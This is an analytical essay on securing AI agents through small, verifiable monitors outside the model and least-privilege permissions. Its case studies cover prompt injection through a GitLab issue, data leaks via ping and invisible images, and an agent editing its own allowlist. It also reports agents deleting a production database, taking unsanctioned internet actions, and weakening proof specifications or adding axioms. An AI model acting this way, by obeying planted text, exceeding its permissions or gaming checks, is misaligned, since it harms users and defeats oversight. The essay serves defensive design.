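Christodorescu, Fernandes, Jha and colleagues conclude that designers should treat the model as untrusted and enforce limits outside it. In 2025 they described the model as a central part of the trusted base of many AI systems, and thought provable defences might be impossible on such a base. In *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, much of the same group excludes the model from the trusted base. Their security argument assumes nothing about how the model behaves, so it should still hold if the developer replaces the model. They also treat the model as a possible attacker of the monitor, so every interface the agent can reach must withstand hostile use, just as an operating system must handle any request from a malicious program.

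The opposing view is that robust training and guard models must provide most of the protection, because the limits people care about are often impossible to write as formal rules. Take "Do not share sensitive data", for example. A home address is sensitive in one email and necessary in another, and no list of files or tools captures the difference. A guard model can at least read the email. Its task is also easier than the agent's in one respect, because it only has to accept or reject a proposed result.

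The group concedes the premise. Words such as "sensitive" and "harmful", they write, depend on context and lie beyond what formal policy languages can express. Their answer is to translate the user's wishes into formal rules before enforcement. Ideally, the natural-language source and the formal policy would agree on every authorization decision in every state the system can reach. Nobody can check this directly, because natural language is ambiguous, so any automatic check is itself probabilistic. They leave three problems open:

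- *Grounding*: somebody has to define the terms that the rules use, such as which websites count as trusted.
- *Checkability*: restricting the form of the instructions and the policy might make the comparison reliable enough to be useful.
- *Synthesis*: the translator should come with a limit on how far its policy can depart from the source, and should be able to revise the policy as the task develops.

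So the proposal moves the uncertain judgement to the writing of the policy rather than eliminating it. This is still an improvement, because a person can read the policy before the agent starts work and, if the translator receives only trusted text, an attacker does not get repeated chances to influence the translator. But these benefits shrink whenever the policy has to change during a task.

One of the two objections the group answers is that robust models and model-based defences are sufficient. They accept that such defences can substantially reduce successful attacks, and that outside controls take engineering effort and make a system slower and less useful. But they reply that a model's reading of an ambiguous instruction is an unreliable basis for authorization, and that its behaviour can change between runs or under hostile input. Adding a guard model does not necessarily fix this,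 since attacks developed separately against the model and the guard can be combined to defeat both. The point about hostile input is much stronger than the point about ambiguity, because whoever writes the formal policy has to interpret the same ambiguous instruction. It supports using guard models as an additional layer, with a monitor behind them that does not depend on their output.

The other objection is that outside controls will not contain a sufficiently capable model, because it will find a flaw in whatever confines it. Agents at OpenAI have already escaped their restrictions through a shared software service and broken into systems at the AI company Hugging Face. The group replies that the incident does not prove containment is impossible, because the designers had not carried out the principles fully. This is true, but one could say the same after any break-in, so it is not much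 evidence that the principles can be carried out fully.

Their positive case is more persuasive. People can explain a decision by pointing to the rule behind it, and they can check the rules and the software that enforces them against a specification. A designer can also safely narrow the set of permitted actions, because everything the old policy excluded stays excluded as long as the monitor works correctly. Retraining a model gives no such assurance, since a change that fixes one bad behaviour may bring back another.

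The position covers only the enforcement of policy at the action boundary, whether a prohibited action results from an attacker, a mistake or a model's own misaligned objectives. It does not cover how to eliminate deception, hallucination (confident false statements) or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) within the model, or the wider question of existential risk. Even in an ordinary product, an agent with permission to write a financial summary can write a false one without making a prohibited request. A designer worried about this needs a way to check the content, such as a second source or a competent reader.

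### Does security thinking fit machine learning at all?

Some researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, doubt that computer security is a good guide to their field. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that advanced AI is nearly certain to end humanity, recommends a "security mindset", a habit of looking for the ways a design could fail. Pope (2023) objected in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* that machine learning has strange properties of its own and that intuitions from security are likely to mislead.

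Pope pointed out that researchers can swap nearby layers of a language model with little loss of performance, and can add together the changes from separate training runs to get a model that is good at several tasks. Such tampering would ruin most security mechanisms. For example, systems add a random string called a salt to each password before scrambling it, and the salt becomes nearly useless if a programmer adds it afterwards instead. The results Pope cited show that models tolerate random changes well, but not that they tolerate changes chosen by an enemy, which are the changes a security engineer cares about.

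Pope's main argument is that nobody is trying to defeat a training method, whereas attackers do try to defeat a security measure. A security measure that blocks 99 percent of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers adapt to it. The training process, he argues, will not change to make a method less effective next time, so a method that gives a model good values 99 percent of the time is very close to a full solution.

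This is a reasonable point about training values, except when the training data is poisoned, because then there is an opponent. It doesn't support using a model as the only guard. Pope accepted that some users deliberately craft inputs to make a deployed model misbehave, and that ChatGPT failed quickly against clever ones. He added that the pressure came from the users, not from the model, which did not steer ordinary conversations towards breaking its own rules. The Hugging Face break-in makes that claim harder to rely on for agents, since no outside attacker directed the agents involved. However, some of their safeguards were off and they were pursuing the tasks of an evaluation, so the incident does not show that they had hostile values.

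Critics replied that a neutral training process can still produce an adversary, so developers need the security mindset when they choose what to train for. Pope agreed that a misaligned AI would be an adversary, but denied that this possibility makes the work of training today's models adversarial. *Where does adversarial pressure come from*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers a more general answer. A safety assumption fails only if it is false, and a learning system learns what is true and false. For example, if developers delete something dangerous from the training data, a capable enough system might infer what is missing from the data that remains.

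That argument explains how a system could discover a bad assumption, but not why it would act on the discovery. A model may infer how to make a poison and never tell anyone. The conclusion follows only if the system also has a goal that the discovery serves, or a user who asks for it. Pope and Yudkowsky disagree about whether training tends to produce such goals.

Experience with attacks on learned systems better supports the security side. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini offered alignment researchers the history of adversarial machine learning, the study of such attacks, as a "cautionary tale". *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recounts that attackers repeatedly got past defences built into image-recognition models and that language models have followed the same pattern. This history is directly relevant to guard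 models, but only indirectly relevant to whether training can give a model good values.

The two camps agree more about what to build than their argument suggests. According to *Useful does not mean secure*, Yudkowsky also treats "niceness as the first line of defense" and warns against ever building a powerful system that works against its makers. Pope wants to avoid hostile systems too, but thinks this is much easier to do. An agent's designer doesn't have to settle that disagreement, because the limits on the agent's actions must hold even when a well-meaning model has just read a malicious web page.

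## Keeping the trusted part small enough to inspect

Saltzer and Schroeder wanted mechanisms small enough to read line by line, because normal use does not reveal unwanted access paths. Researchers have since gone further for a few very small programs, using machine-checked mathematical proofs to show that the code does what its specification requires. The best-known example shows how much a designer can gain from economy of mechanism and how small the program has to be.

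### What it cost to prove seL4

The kernel of an operating system runs with the hardware's full privilege, so one error in it can defeat every protection above it. Mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, cites a public list showing about ten critical exploits a year for Linux. The seL4 kernel, which Heiser helped build, has 10,000 to 12,000 lines. Its designers left out everything that could run as an ordinary program, including file systems, networking and device drivers. The kernel only shares out memory and processor time, controls which programs may communicate, and handles interrupts and errors from the hardware.

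The team wrote a specification of the kernel's behaviour and, in 2009, finished proving that the C code follows it and does nothing else. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, the proof covered 7,500 of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C at the time. The proof was 200,000 lines long, about 3,500 printed pages. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, put the labour at 2.2 person-years for the kernel and 20.5 for the proof, including 9 for general tools. With later additions, the proofs now exceed a million lines.

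A kernel can follow its specification and still be insecure, because the specification may permit something harmful. The team therefore proved separately that seL4 can enforce integrity, meaning that no program can change data without authorization. This took only 7.4 person-months, because they could reason about the short specification instead of the code. Proving confidentiality took about 41 person-months. The team first had to change the scheduler, because its decisions about which program runs next could pass information between programs that were supposed to be isolated. They also had to rewrite parts of the specification that left the outcome open, because information could leak through how those choices were made.

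Heiser reports that verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so a specification twice as long takes about four times the work. Dividing a program into independent modules reduces the work, but seL4 has few such modules. Klein and colleagues note that shrinking the kernel made its parts depend on each other more. Counting lines of code is therefore not enough to judge economy of mechanism, which requires a design to be both simple and small, because a designer can achieve one at the expense of the other.

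### What the proof leaves to human readers

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what could still go wrong. The proof assumes the correctness of about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors, some 1,200 lines of startup code, and the code that manages the processor's caches. It also assumes that the hardware works and that no device overwrites the kernel's memory directly. The confidentiality proof does not cover timing channels, through which one program learns something from how long another takes. Heiser adds that the proofs currently apply only when the kernel runs on a single processor core.

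The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports no functional correctness defects in the proved code since 2009, but some defects in every class of unproved code. The comparison is unusually good because the same project maintained both kinds of code over the same years. But much of the unproved code deals directly with hardware, where mistakes may be easier to make.

In July 2026 the developers announced a critical defect in the cache code, described in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026). A program could keep its permission for a piece of memory after the memory was unmapped, then ask the kernel to perform cache maintenance on it. The kernel did not check whether the memory was still mapped, and crashed. The defect affected all previous versions on certain 32-bit Arm processors, including configurations with a proof. The proof was still valid because it assumed that the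 cache code was correct.

This defect complicates the 1975 argument. The unproved parts are small, and the Foundation describes them as thoroughly reviewed by hand, yet the defect survived. Small size makes careful review possible but doesn't guarantee that reviewers will find every defect. The developers have since audited the code outside the proofs for version 17, and in the seL4 Foundation's *The world's most highly assured and fastest operating system kernel* they thank the AI company Anthropic for reporting a number of the issues. A list of assumptions helps auditors know where to look.

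seL4 has also survived a public attack. In 2021 the US defence research agency DARPA invited hackers at the DEF CON conference to take over a drone that ran on it, and nobody succeeded. By the standard of Anderson's panel in 1972, a failed attack leaves the security of a system unknown, so the proof is much better evidence than the drone.

A kernel without file systems or drivers is hard to use, and Heiser concedes that this has held back adoption. In response, his group built LionsOS, a set of small components that run on seL4. Its driver for one Ethernet controller has 569 lines, compared with 4,775 in the Linux driver for the same controller. The designers kept the code small by fixing the policy for each use of the system instead of supporting every possible policy. The same approach suits agents, because a monitor for one company's mail agent can be far smaller than a general framework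 that has to accept any tool and any policy.

### Why a short program with a large network is not small

The software that runs a language model can be very short. Andrej Karpathy's llama2.c, for example, runs models with the Llama 2 architecture in about 700 lines of C. An engineer can read all of it in an afternoon and learn how the program multiplies the model's weights by its inputs, but not which emails the model would approve, because that depends on the weights.

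The program is in effect an interpreter for the weights, so anyone who wants to know what it will do has to read the weights too. Kimi K2, an openly published model from July 2025, has about a trillion parameters, roughly 100 million for every line of seL4. Trustworthy Systems compares its 200,000-line proof to a stack of paper half a metre high; printed with one parameter per line, Kimi K2 would make a stack about 2,500 kilometres high.

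Kimi K2 uses only about 32 billion of its parameters for each token. This saves computing time, but it doesn't make the mechanism smaller, because the input affects which parameters the model uses, and an attacker may control part of the input.

Even this comparison understates how hard the model is to inspect, because a programmer can usually understand a line of code, while a single weight means almost nothing by itself. The seL4 team also had a specification to prove the code against, and a guard model has no such specification.

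### Putting a small program in charge

The most practical solution is to leave enforcement to a conventional monitor outside the model, such as the interpreter that the research system CaMeL puts between the model and its tools.

The designer still has to count everything the monitor relies on. Suppose that 500 lines of code check the recipient of every message an agent sends. The trusted part also includes the list of permitted recipients, the program that edits the list, and the code that interprets addresses. If the monitor and the mail server interpret an unusual address differently, a message can pass the check and still go to the wrong person. A good way to find such dependencies is to work backwards from the harmful effect, checking whether an error in each component could cause it.

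The operating system is usually the largest item in this count. If the monitor shares a Linux kernel with the agent's command shell, the agent may be able to bypass the monitor through a flaw in that kernel. Heiser describes avoiding this by running Linux in a virtual machine, a simulated computer, on top of seL4, and running sensitive components outside that virtual machine. An agent that took over its Linux system would still have only the channels the designer gave the virtual machine. The monitor may need its own network driver and other software outside the virtual machine, and these stay in the trusted part if their failure would break the protection.

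Small components are also easier to prove correct. Most parts of a LionsOS system have fewer than 500 lines of code, and Heiser reports that early work shows automated tools can feasibly verify such parts one at a time, because seL4 enforces the boundaries between them. A monitor of similar size might be verifiable in the same way. Its designer should therefore put extra features, such as logging displays, user accounts and report generation, in other programs.

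A smaller guard model is a weaker alternative. Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2, published in 2025 to detect prompt injection, comes in a version with 22 million parameters, about 1/45,000 as many as Kimi K2. A guard that small costs little enough to run on every input, and developers can test it more extensively for the same money. But people can't read 22 million weights either, so it doesn't satisfy the first principle. A small guard may also miss instructions that the larger agent can follow, such as those written in code or in an uncommon language.

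### Can a network be made readable?

Researchers have also tried to prove things about the network itself. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues did this for experimental networks that advised aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each network had 300 units that pass on a positive number and turn a negative one into zero. Once it is known which units are passing their number on and which are outputting zero, the network reduces to a linear formula that a computer can check easily. However, 300 units can have up to 2<sup>300</sup> combinations of these states. The team's program, Reluplex, avoided examining most of them. It proved, for example, that a network would never output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was approaching from directly ahead within a given range of distances and speeds.

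That is a security-style guarantee, because it covers every input in the range. Later methods handled image networks with millions of parameters, but mostly for small changes to one chosen image. A guard model's size is only part of what makes it hard to verify. The aircraft networks took five numbers as input, so an engineer could say exactly which situations the proof should cover. Nobody can give an equally exact definition of the set of all emails that contain a hidden instruction.

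Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the parts of a trained network do, offers another kind of inspection. In 2024, Jason Gross and colleagues tested whether such understanding could shorten a proof. They trained tiny networks, built like language models, to pick the largest number from a short list. Running such a network on every possible list proves how accurate it is, but the computation grows quickly with the length of the list. The team used their explanation of the network to prove a minimum accuracy with less computation, and better explanations brought that minimum closer to the true accuracy. The main obstacle was small errors with no apparent structure, which add up when a proof has to allow for the worst case of each. The proofs also covered average accuracy, so an attacker who chooses the input could still pick one that the network gets wrong.

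In 2025, researchers at OpenAI tried to make neural networks easier to understand by forcing most of the weights to be zero during training, so that each unit had few connections. They could then isolate small circuits for simple tasks, such as closing a quotation in code with the same kind of mark that opened it. The constraint made models less capable for their size, and the team had not managed to keep models understandable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

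Researchers have explained selected behaviours of full-sized models. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers traced the internal steps of Claude 3.5 Haiku and reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Such tracing can help a developer find out why a guard failed. It falls far short of Saltzer and Schroeder's line-by-line inspection, which is supposed to find the unwanted path before an attacker does, because an attacker can choose prompts from the other three quarters.

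### Using AI agents to write the proofs

Few products have a proved trusted part because proofs like seL4's take so much labour. AI may reduce that labour considerably. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) had agents built on Claude Code verify xv6, a small kernel that universities use for teaching. A separate program, Rocq, checked every step of the proof, so the researchers did not have to trust the agents or read most of what the agents wrote.

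| | seL4, first proof | xv6 |
|---|---|---|
| Finished | 2009 | 2026 |
| Code covered | 7,500 lines of C | 6,657 lines of C and assembly |
| Length of proof | 200,000 lines | 1.6 million lines, about a fifth generated by conventional tools |
| Labour | 20.5 person-years, including 9 for general tools | 102 days for two researchers with agents |
| Start-up and assembly code | assumed correct | proved |
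| Processor cores | one | eight |
| Secrecy between programs | proved later, except for timing | not covered |

Even if both researchers worked every day, they spent less than one person-year. The ratio to seL4 doesn't isolate what AI contributed, because the proofs establish different things and the later team could use seventeen more years of published methods and an existing model of the processor. The work was also far from automatic, since the two typed 6,058 prompts and had to devise the main abstractions themselves. When they gave an agent a goal that they, the researchers, didn't fully understand, it would keep producing lemmas for days without getting closer to a proof.

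The proof effort exposed 11 bugs in xv6, ten in the kernel and one in a user program. One could make the processor run instructions left over from an earlier program after the kernel had loaded a new one. xv6 is small enough for students to study and modify, so the bugs are further evidence that people miss serious errors in code they can read. The developers had not noticed these errors through ordinary use either, which supports the original reason for the principle.

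Even with a proof, somebody has to check that the theorem means what its users think it means. For the main xv6 theorem, this means reading about 4,600 lines of definitions and a model of the RISC-V processor that takes some 21,000 lines in Rocq, which together are longer than the kernel. But the processor model is a public standard that other projects can reuse and correct, and the researchers tested their version of the whole machine against an emulator, a real circuit board and a simulated processor. They also found an error in the standard model while writing the proof.

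The agents' mistakes show why a person needs to read the theorem. One agent could not prove a buggy function correct, so it changed the kernel's code and added an axiom, a statement that Rocq accepts without proof. Another part of the project was supposed to show that files survive a power failure, but for a time its theorem assumed that the disk returned to its original contents at every restart, which made the result worthless. A long project document mentioned this problem, but the researchers had not read all of it and learned of the problem only when they asked an agent whether the work was finished.

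Rocq could not have caught the second mistake, because a proof from a useless assumption can still be valid. The first is easier to detect, since Rocq can list every axiom a theorem depends on. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran this check routinely. They also kept specifications and proofs in separate files, after finding that agents would otherwise weaken a specification to make it easier to prove. Anyone who commissions an AI-written proof of a monitor should do the same, and read the final theorem and its assumptions first.

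Agents may help even more with maintenance. Any change to xv6 altered the compiled program and broke proofs throughout the project, but an agent could repair them within several hours. An agent's tools change often, so if proofs about its monitor took months to update, they would soon no longer apply to the monitor in use.

### The limits of a small monitor's policy

A monitor can enforce only what its policy can express, even if every line of it is proved correct. In xv6, for example, the kernel correctly lets the person at the console overwrite the file that contains the command shell, because its rules allow that command. Afterwards the kernel still protects itself, but the proof does not cover what appears on the screen, even after a restart.

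A second example is closer to an agent. xv6 can run an unknown program in a sandbox that blocks it from opening or deleting files and from stopping other programs. Kaashoek and Zeldovich proved that the program can alter the file system only through files that were already open when it started. The program can still write to the screen, so it could display a fake command prompt and wait for the user to type. Their theorem therefore allows any output until the machine restarts. An agent in a proved sandbox could mislead its user in the same way, through a channel that the user wants it to have.

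The designer can try to write a richer policy. Christodorescu and colleagues favour policy languages that a tool can analyse to work out how each new rule changes the agent's total privileges. They also recommend using reliable facts from outside the model. SkillFence, a system for voice assistants, draws on the user's browsing history and installed apps to help correct the assistant's mistakes about what the user meant. A mail monitor could check the user's address book and refuse to send attachments to anyone who isn't in it.

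That rule needs only a few lines of code, but it blocks legitimate messages to new customers and lets the agent send the wrong file to an existing one. To prevent the second error, the designer might label files by project, then add exceptions for files that belong to two projects, then call a model to judge the cases that the labels don't settle. Each step makes the policy fit the user's wishes better but gives an inspector more to read, and the last step puts a model back into the trusted part. It is usually better to stop before that step and send the unsettled cases to a person.

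## Starting from no access and granting only what the task needs

Even a monitor proved correct is only as useful as the policy it enforces. Two of the 1975 principles guide that policy. Fail-safe defaults determine what happens to a request that nobody considered, and least privilege determines how much access to grant. Together, they mean that an agent's designer should start with an empty list of permissions and add only what the task needs.

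### Why start with an empty list

Saltzer and Schroeder argued in 1975 that a mistake in a list of permissions gets noticed because someone is refused access and complains, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets someone in unnoticed. They expected such mistakes because some objects in a large system will always get too little thought. The designer should therefore have to justify each grant of access rather than each refusal.

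The principle applies to the software as well as to the list. If the monitor crashes or cannot interpret a request, the action should not happen. A programmer can break this rule with a few careless lines, for example by catching an error from the permission check and running the tool anyway.

Starting from no access protects against what designers forget to restrict, but not against permissions they grant on purpose without understanding everything those permissions allow. Several agents have leaked data through such permissions.

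### Refusal training as a list of prohibitions

Developers commonly use two methods to keep a model from giving harmful help. In refusal training, they show the model examples of requests it should decline and adjust its weights until it declines those and similar ones. They can also use a harm classifier, a separate model that checks prompts or answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Both methods allow whatever isn't recognized as harmful, as a list of prohibitions does, except that the prohibitions are learned from examples instead of written out.

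Classifiers' mistakes follow the pattern Saltzer and Schroeder described in 1975. A user who is refused an answer to an innocent question complains, and the developer can correct the mistake, but someone who finds a wording that gets past the classifier has good reason not to report it.

Prohibitions can still be worth having. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested Anthropic's classifiers on 10,000 synthetic prompts designed to defeat the model's training. The classifiers cut the share that succeeded from 86 percent to 4.4 percent and raised refusals of ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. But the test covered only attacks the developers had thought of, so it could not reveal gaps they hadn't noticed.

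A developer can reverse the default in a narrow product. A shop's assistant, for example, can choose from approved answers about orders and returns. But nobody can list every acceptable answer for a general assistant. The developer could set the classifier to release only text that it rates as almost certainly harmless, but this only moves the threshold. A permission list refuses whatever nobody considered, whereas a classifier scores every input, including inputs unlike anything in its training, for which it may give a high-confidence score that is wrong.

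Actions are easier, because a designer can count an agent's tools and files. Even here, teams often begin with prohibitions. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, says that a short list of hard denials is a reasonable first step for a team just getting started. But such a list is inadequate on its own, because a rule that blocks the usual command for deleting files does not stop an agent from writing a three-line program to delete them.

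### When the agent looks for another route

In 1975, a refusal usually reached a person, who would complain to an administrator. An AI agent receives the refusal as an error message and may try something else. The argument for permission lists depends on somebody noticing the refusal, so this weakens it.

IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems* describes a May 2026 incident at PocketOS, which provides software for automotive businesses. An agent ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task and responded by deleting the production database and the backups. The company's chief executive blamed a blanket permission to run deletion commands without confirmation. The mismatch stopped the agent from doing what it had planned, as a failed check should, but the agent then did the damage using a different permission that the task did not need.

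Agents also go beyond their task without meeting any barrier. The UK AI Security Institute ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, according to *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026). One agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, and there was a campaign to persuade a maintainer to approve it. The agents didn't need to escape the sandbox to do any of this, because they could already do more than their operators intended.

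NIST's *Back to the Future*, a 2026 post by two of the US standards institute's identity specialists, warns that even an agent with strictly limited authorization may get around those limits by exploiting vulnerabilities or finding orphaned credentials, which are passwords and keys that nobody is tracking.

A permission list therefore keeps only part of its advantage over a list of prohibitions. It still blocks an action the designer overlooked, whoever asks for it. But the mistake may go unnoticed if the agent works around it, and every refusal can prompt the agent to search its remaining permissions for another way. Such a search is more dangerous under a list of prohibitions, because the agent can still do anything the designer forgot to prohibit, whereas a permission list leaves it a short set of alternatives that somebody has at least considered.

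The designer can restore much of the original benefit by sending refusals to a person or a log as well as to the agent, and by stopping the task after a few of them. The error message can tell the agent to report the problem and wait, but the model may not obey. Removing stray credentials from the agent's environment is more reliable because it works whatever the model does.

### Working out the rights for one task

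Christodorescu and colleagues' GitLab example is small enough to work through. They spell out the rights for the first request, the comment on issue 745, and the same reasoning gives the rights for the summary that the user asks for next:

| Right | Comment on issue 745 | Summarize issue 745 |
|---|---|---|
| Open issue 745 | yes | yes |
| Write in its comment box | yes | no |
| Open issues that 745 depends on | no | perhaps |
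| Anything else in GitLab or the user's browser session | no | no |

Nobody could have filled in this table before the user made the request, because the user might instead have asked the same agent, with the same tools, to close the issue or invite a new colleague to the project. A standing policy would have to permit all of these tasks, so an agent that only had to write a summary would also have permission to post comments and invite strangers.

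Suppose an outsider adds a line to issue 745 instructing any AI agent to copy the project's private settings into a comment. An agent summarizing the issue under the standing policy can obey, because that policy lets it read the settings and post comments. Under the policy for a summary, it can do neither, so the worst the outsider can achieve is a misleading summary.

The right to comment should therefore end when the comment is posted. If the designer adds rights for each new task without removing the old ones, the agent's privileges grow throughout the conversation while its context fills up with text from strangers.

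Even the narrow policy for the comment controls only where the agent writes, not what it writes. For a fixed message such as "we're done", the software can set the text before the agent opens the page and then permit only that text. This would not work for a reply that depends on the issue's content.

The case marked "perhaps" in the table is harder to decide. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent that finds that issue 745 depends on another issue and decides to summarize both, as a helpful colleague would. But if the policy allows the agent to read every issue that 745 links to, anyone who can edit 745 can expand the agent's access by adding links. That is tolerable if the summary goes only to the user, who could read those issues anyway. It becomes dangerous if the agent can also write somewhere that the person who added the links can read. A designer can allow linked issues within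 the same project and have the agent ask before reading any others.

### Systems that write task-specific permissions

No company can pay a security engineer to fill in such a table for every request, so researchers have tried to automate the work.

Shi, He and colleagues (2025) built *Progent*, in which each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments. A rule might allow payments only to listed recipients. Whoever writes the policy also chooses what happens after a blocked call, such as sending the agent a message, asking the user a question or ending the run. This directly addresses the problem of agents that look for another route. People can write the rules by hand or have a model generate them from the user's request.

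The researchers tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated office, travel, messaging and banking tasks with 629 test cases in which planted text is meant to divert the agent. In the first version of the paper, Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 41.2 percent to 2.2 percent. A later version reported 0 percent, with the agents still able to do their work. However, writing policies for a benchmark whose tasks are known is much easier than anticipating what customers will ask for. Rules about which tools an agent may use also help least when the attack and the task need the same tool. If the user asks the agent to pay an invoice and the attacker changes the account number on it, only a condition on the recipient can stop the payment.

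Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) presented Conseca, which has a model write the rules for each task, in *Contextual Agent Security*. They argued that any fixed policy must be either too loose or too strict, since deleting an email is right in one task and wrong in another. They ran a trial with an agent that handled files and email on a Linux computer, and the results supported this: a permissive fixed policy let inappropriate actions through, and a restrictive one stopped legitimate work. The trial was a proof of concept, too small to estimate how often the model writes a bad policy.

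Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) don't let the model decide which permissions to grant. Their system, *MiniScope*, uses the permission scopes that online services already define, each covering a group of operations such as reading mail. It works out how the scopes are related, computes a minimal set that covers the calls the agent needs, and asks the user for permission, much as a phone does before an app can use the camera. On synthetic tasks drawn from ten popular applications, it added 1 to 6 percent to the running time and granted fewer permissions than a method that had a model choose them. These figures measure running time and excess permissions, so they aren't comparable with Progent's figures for attacks.

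MiniScope cannot be more precise than the scopes it works with. For example, the `api` scope of a GitLab access token allows reading and writing across all the projects that the user can reach, and MiniScope cannot narrow it to commenting on issue 745. To grant only that right, the designer would have to put a narrower tool in front of the service and give the agent permission to use the tool, but never the token itself.

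All three systems also depend on someone or something knowing what the task requires. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an agent with more access does its task better but can also do more harm. A user who gives a vague request because he wants the agent to work out the details has not yet decided how to balance the two.

### Permissions that are wider than they look

The attack on Claude Code succeeded through `ping`, which was on a list of permitted commands. The designers presumably thought it was harmless, but `ping` looks up the name it is given, so permission to run it with any argument was permission to send short messages to anyone.

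The mistake allowed access that should have been refused, and normal use would never have revealed it. An over-broad entry on a permission list therefore behaves like a gap in a list of prohibitions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this a violation of least privilege, because the agent did not need constant access to every shell command with unrestricted arguments.

The same paper describes a similar leak in ChatGPT's Mac application. Planted text got into the feature that stores a user's preferences between conversations. From then on, the application sent the user's conversations to an attacker by loading an invisible image whose web address contained the conversation. As in the earlier case, the application could send data to any server because it was allowed to load images from any server.

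The paper's summary marks six of eleven attacks on agents as violations of least privilege, and its discussion of the ChatGPT leak adds a seventh. The researchers chose these cases to illustrate their principles, so the count does not show how common such violations are among attacks in general.

A designer can look for such entries by asking what each permitted action can send and to whom, as well as what it is for. Commands that run other programs deserve particular suspicion, since allowing one also allows everything it can run. The entry for `ping` could name the few computers the agent may contact. It would be safer still to run the agent in a sandbox where even name lookups reach only approved addresses, because then the designer would not have to understand every command.

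The right to change permissions deserves separate attention. In Saltzer and Schroeder's example, finding out whether O'Hara can get at file X means checking whether he has access now, whether he can change the access list for the file, whether he can change who may change that list, and so on. In 2025, the programming agent Amp could edit the settings file that listed the commands it was allowed to run, so text planted by an attacker could make it approve its own commands. An agent's policy should therefore be stored where the agent cannot edit it.

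### Meta's Rule of Two

When a full policy for each task is too much work, a cruder limit can help. Meta (2025), in *Agents Rule of Two*, proposed that an agent should have at most two of these three properties within a session:

- it processes input that may be untrustworthy;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change something or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs to read text that could carry an attacker's instruction, access data worth stealing, and send data out should not work without supervision, because a typical theft by prompt injection requires all three. The agent needs a person's approval or some other reliable check, or else it has to start a new session with an empty context.

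If the project is private, the GitLab agent breaks the rule in its first task, because it reads a page that outsiders may have written and can then post on it. The designer could comply by splitting the work between two sessions. The first would post the comment through a tool that does not return the text of the page. A fresh session without write access would then read the issue and produce the summary.

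The rule's advantage is that a developer can apply it without formal policies or a model to write them. But the programmer Simon Willison objected that an agent which reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm even without access to private data. The rule also targets prompt injection, so it does little to prevent an agent's own mistakes. It allows an agent that handles only trusted input to have both of the other properties, and the PocketOS agent deleted a database without any reported attacker. Meta presented the rule as a supplement to least privilege, and the PocketOS case shows why designers should treat it that way.

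### Can least privilege apply to what a model knows?

An access control list can stop a model from reading a file, but not from using a fact stored in its weights. If a model learned in training how to culture a dangerous virus, only its refusals keep that knowledge from the people who use it. The nearest equivalent of withholding a permission is to keep the knowledge out of the training data.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with 6.9-billion-parameter language models trained from scratch. They used a list of technical terms to flag suspicious documents and a classifier to select which of those to remove. The models trained on the filtered data lacked much of the knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon, and showed no loss in unrelated abilities. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on up to 300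 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this retraining more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after the initial training.

Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* reported a smaller effect the same year. A model trained on filtered data correctly answered 30.8 percent of multiple-choice questions on weapons of mass destruction, compared with 33.7 percent without filtering. Random guessing would get 25 percent right, so filtering removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing.

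These experiments show that developers can withhold knowledge, but only coarsely. The decision applies to every user and every task, so a vaccine researcher is denied the same knowledge as a terrorist. The filter is also a list of prohibitions, since it keeps any document it does not flag as dangerous. And the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could still use dangerous information when it was in the prompt, so an agent with a search tool might look it up.

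Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, came closer to a permission that a developer can grant to some users. During training, they directed what a small model learned from biology articles into a particular set of weights, which they could then delete. In principle, a developer could give the full model to approved laboratories and the reduced one to everybody else. The separation may not be as clean in a model thousands of times larger. A designer does better to keep most knowledge that only some people should have in documents outside the model, where ordinary permissions work for each user and task.

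### When refusing is not safe

Denying access can cause harm, although the principle of fail-safe defaults is based on the assumption that it doesn't. Saltzer and Schroeder noted that if an owner withdraws a user's access to a file in use, immediate withdrawal may cause serious disruption, but letting the user finish may be unacceptable if the file is sensitive.

An agent's task can have many points where stopping does damage. Suppose an agent is moving customer records to a new database, and the monitor refuses a request after the agent has deleted half of the old records but before it has written them to the new database. The refusal protects what the agent asked to access but leaves the company without those records. An attacker who cannot steal anything may still be able to cause this loss by planting text that makes the agent request something forbidden at such a point.

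The whole monitor can also fail. *What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires*, an article from the authorization software company Permit.io about a US National Security Agency advisory, says that if the policy service becomes unavailable, a company using it must either halt critical work or let agents continue unchecked.

A better approach is to design the task so that it can stop safely partway through. Databases offer transactions, in which either all the steps take effect or none do. Where a transaction is impossible, the agent can copy data before deleting it, and the monitor can check the permissions for a whole group of steps before the first irreversible one. The policy should also grant the rights needed to undo unfinished work, preferably to a simple program rather than to the agent.

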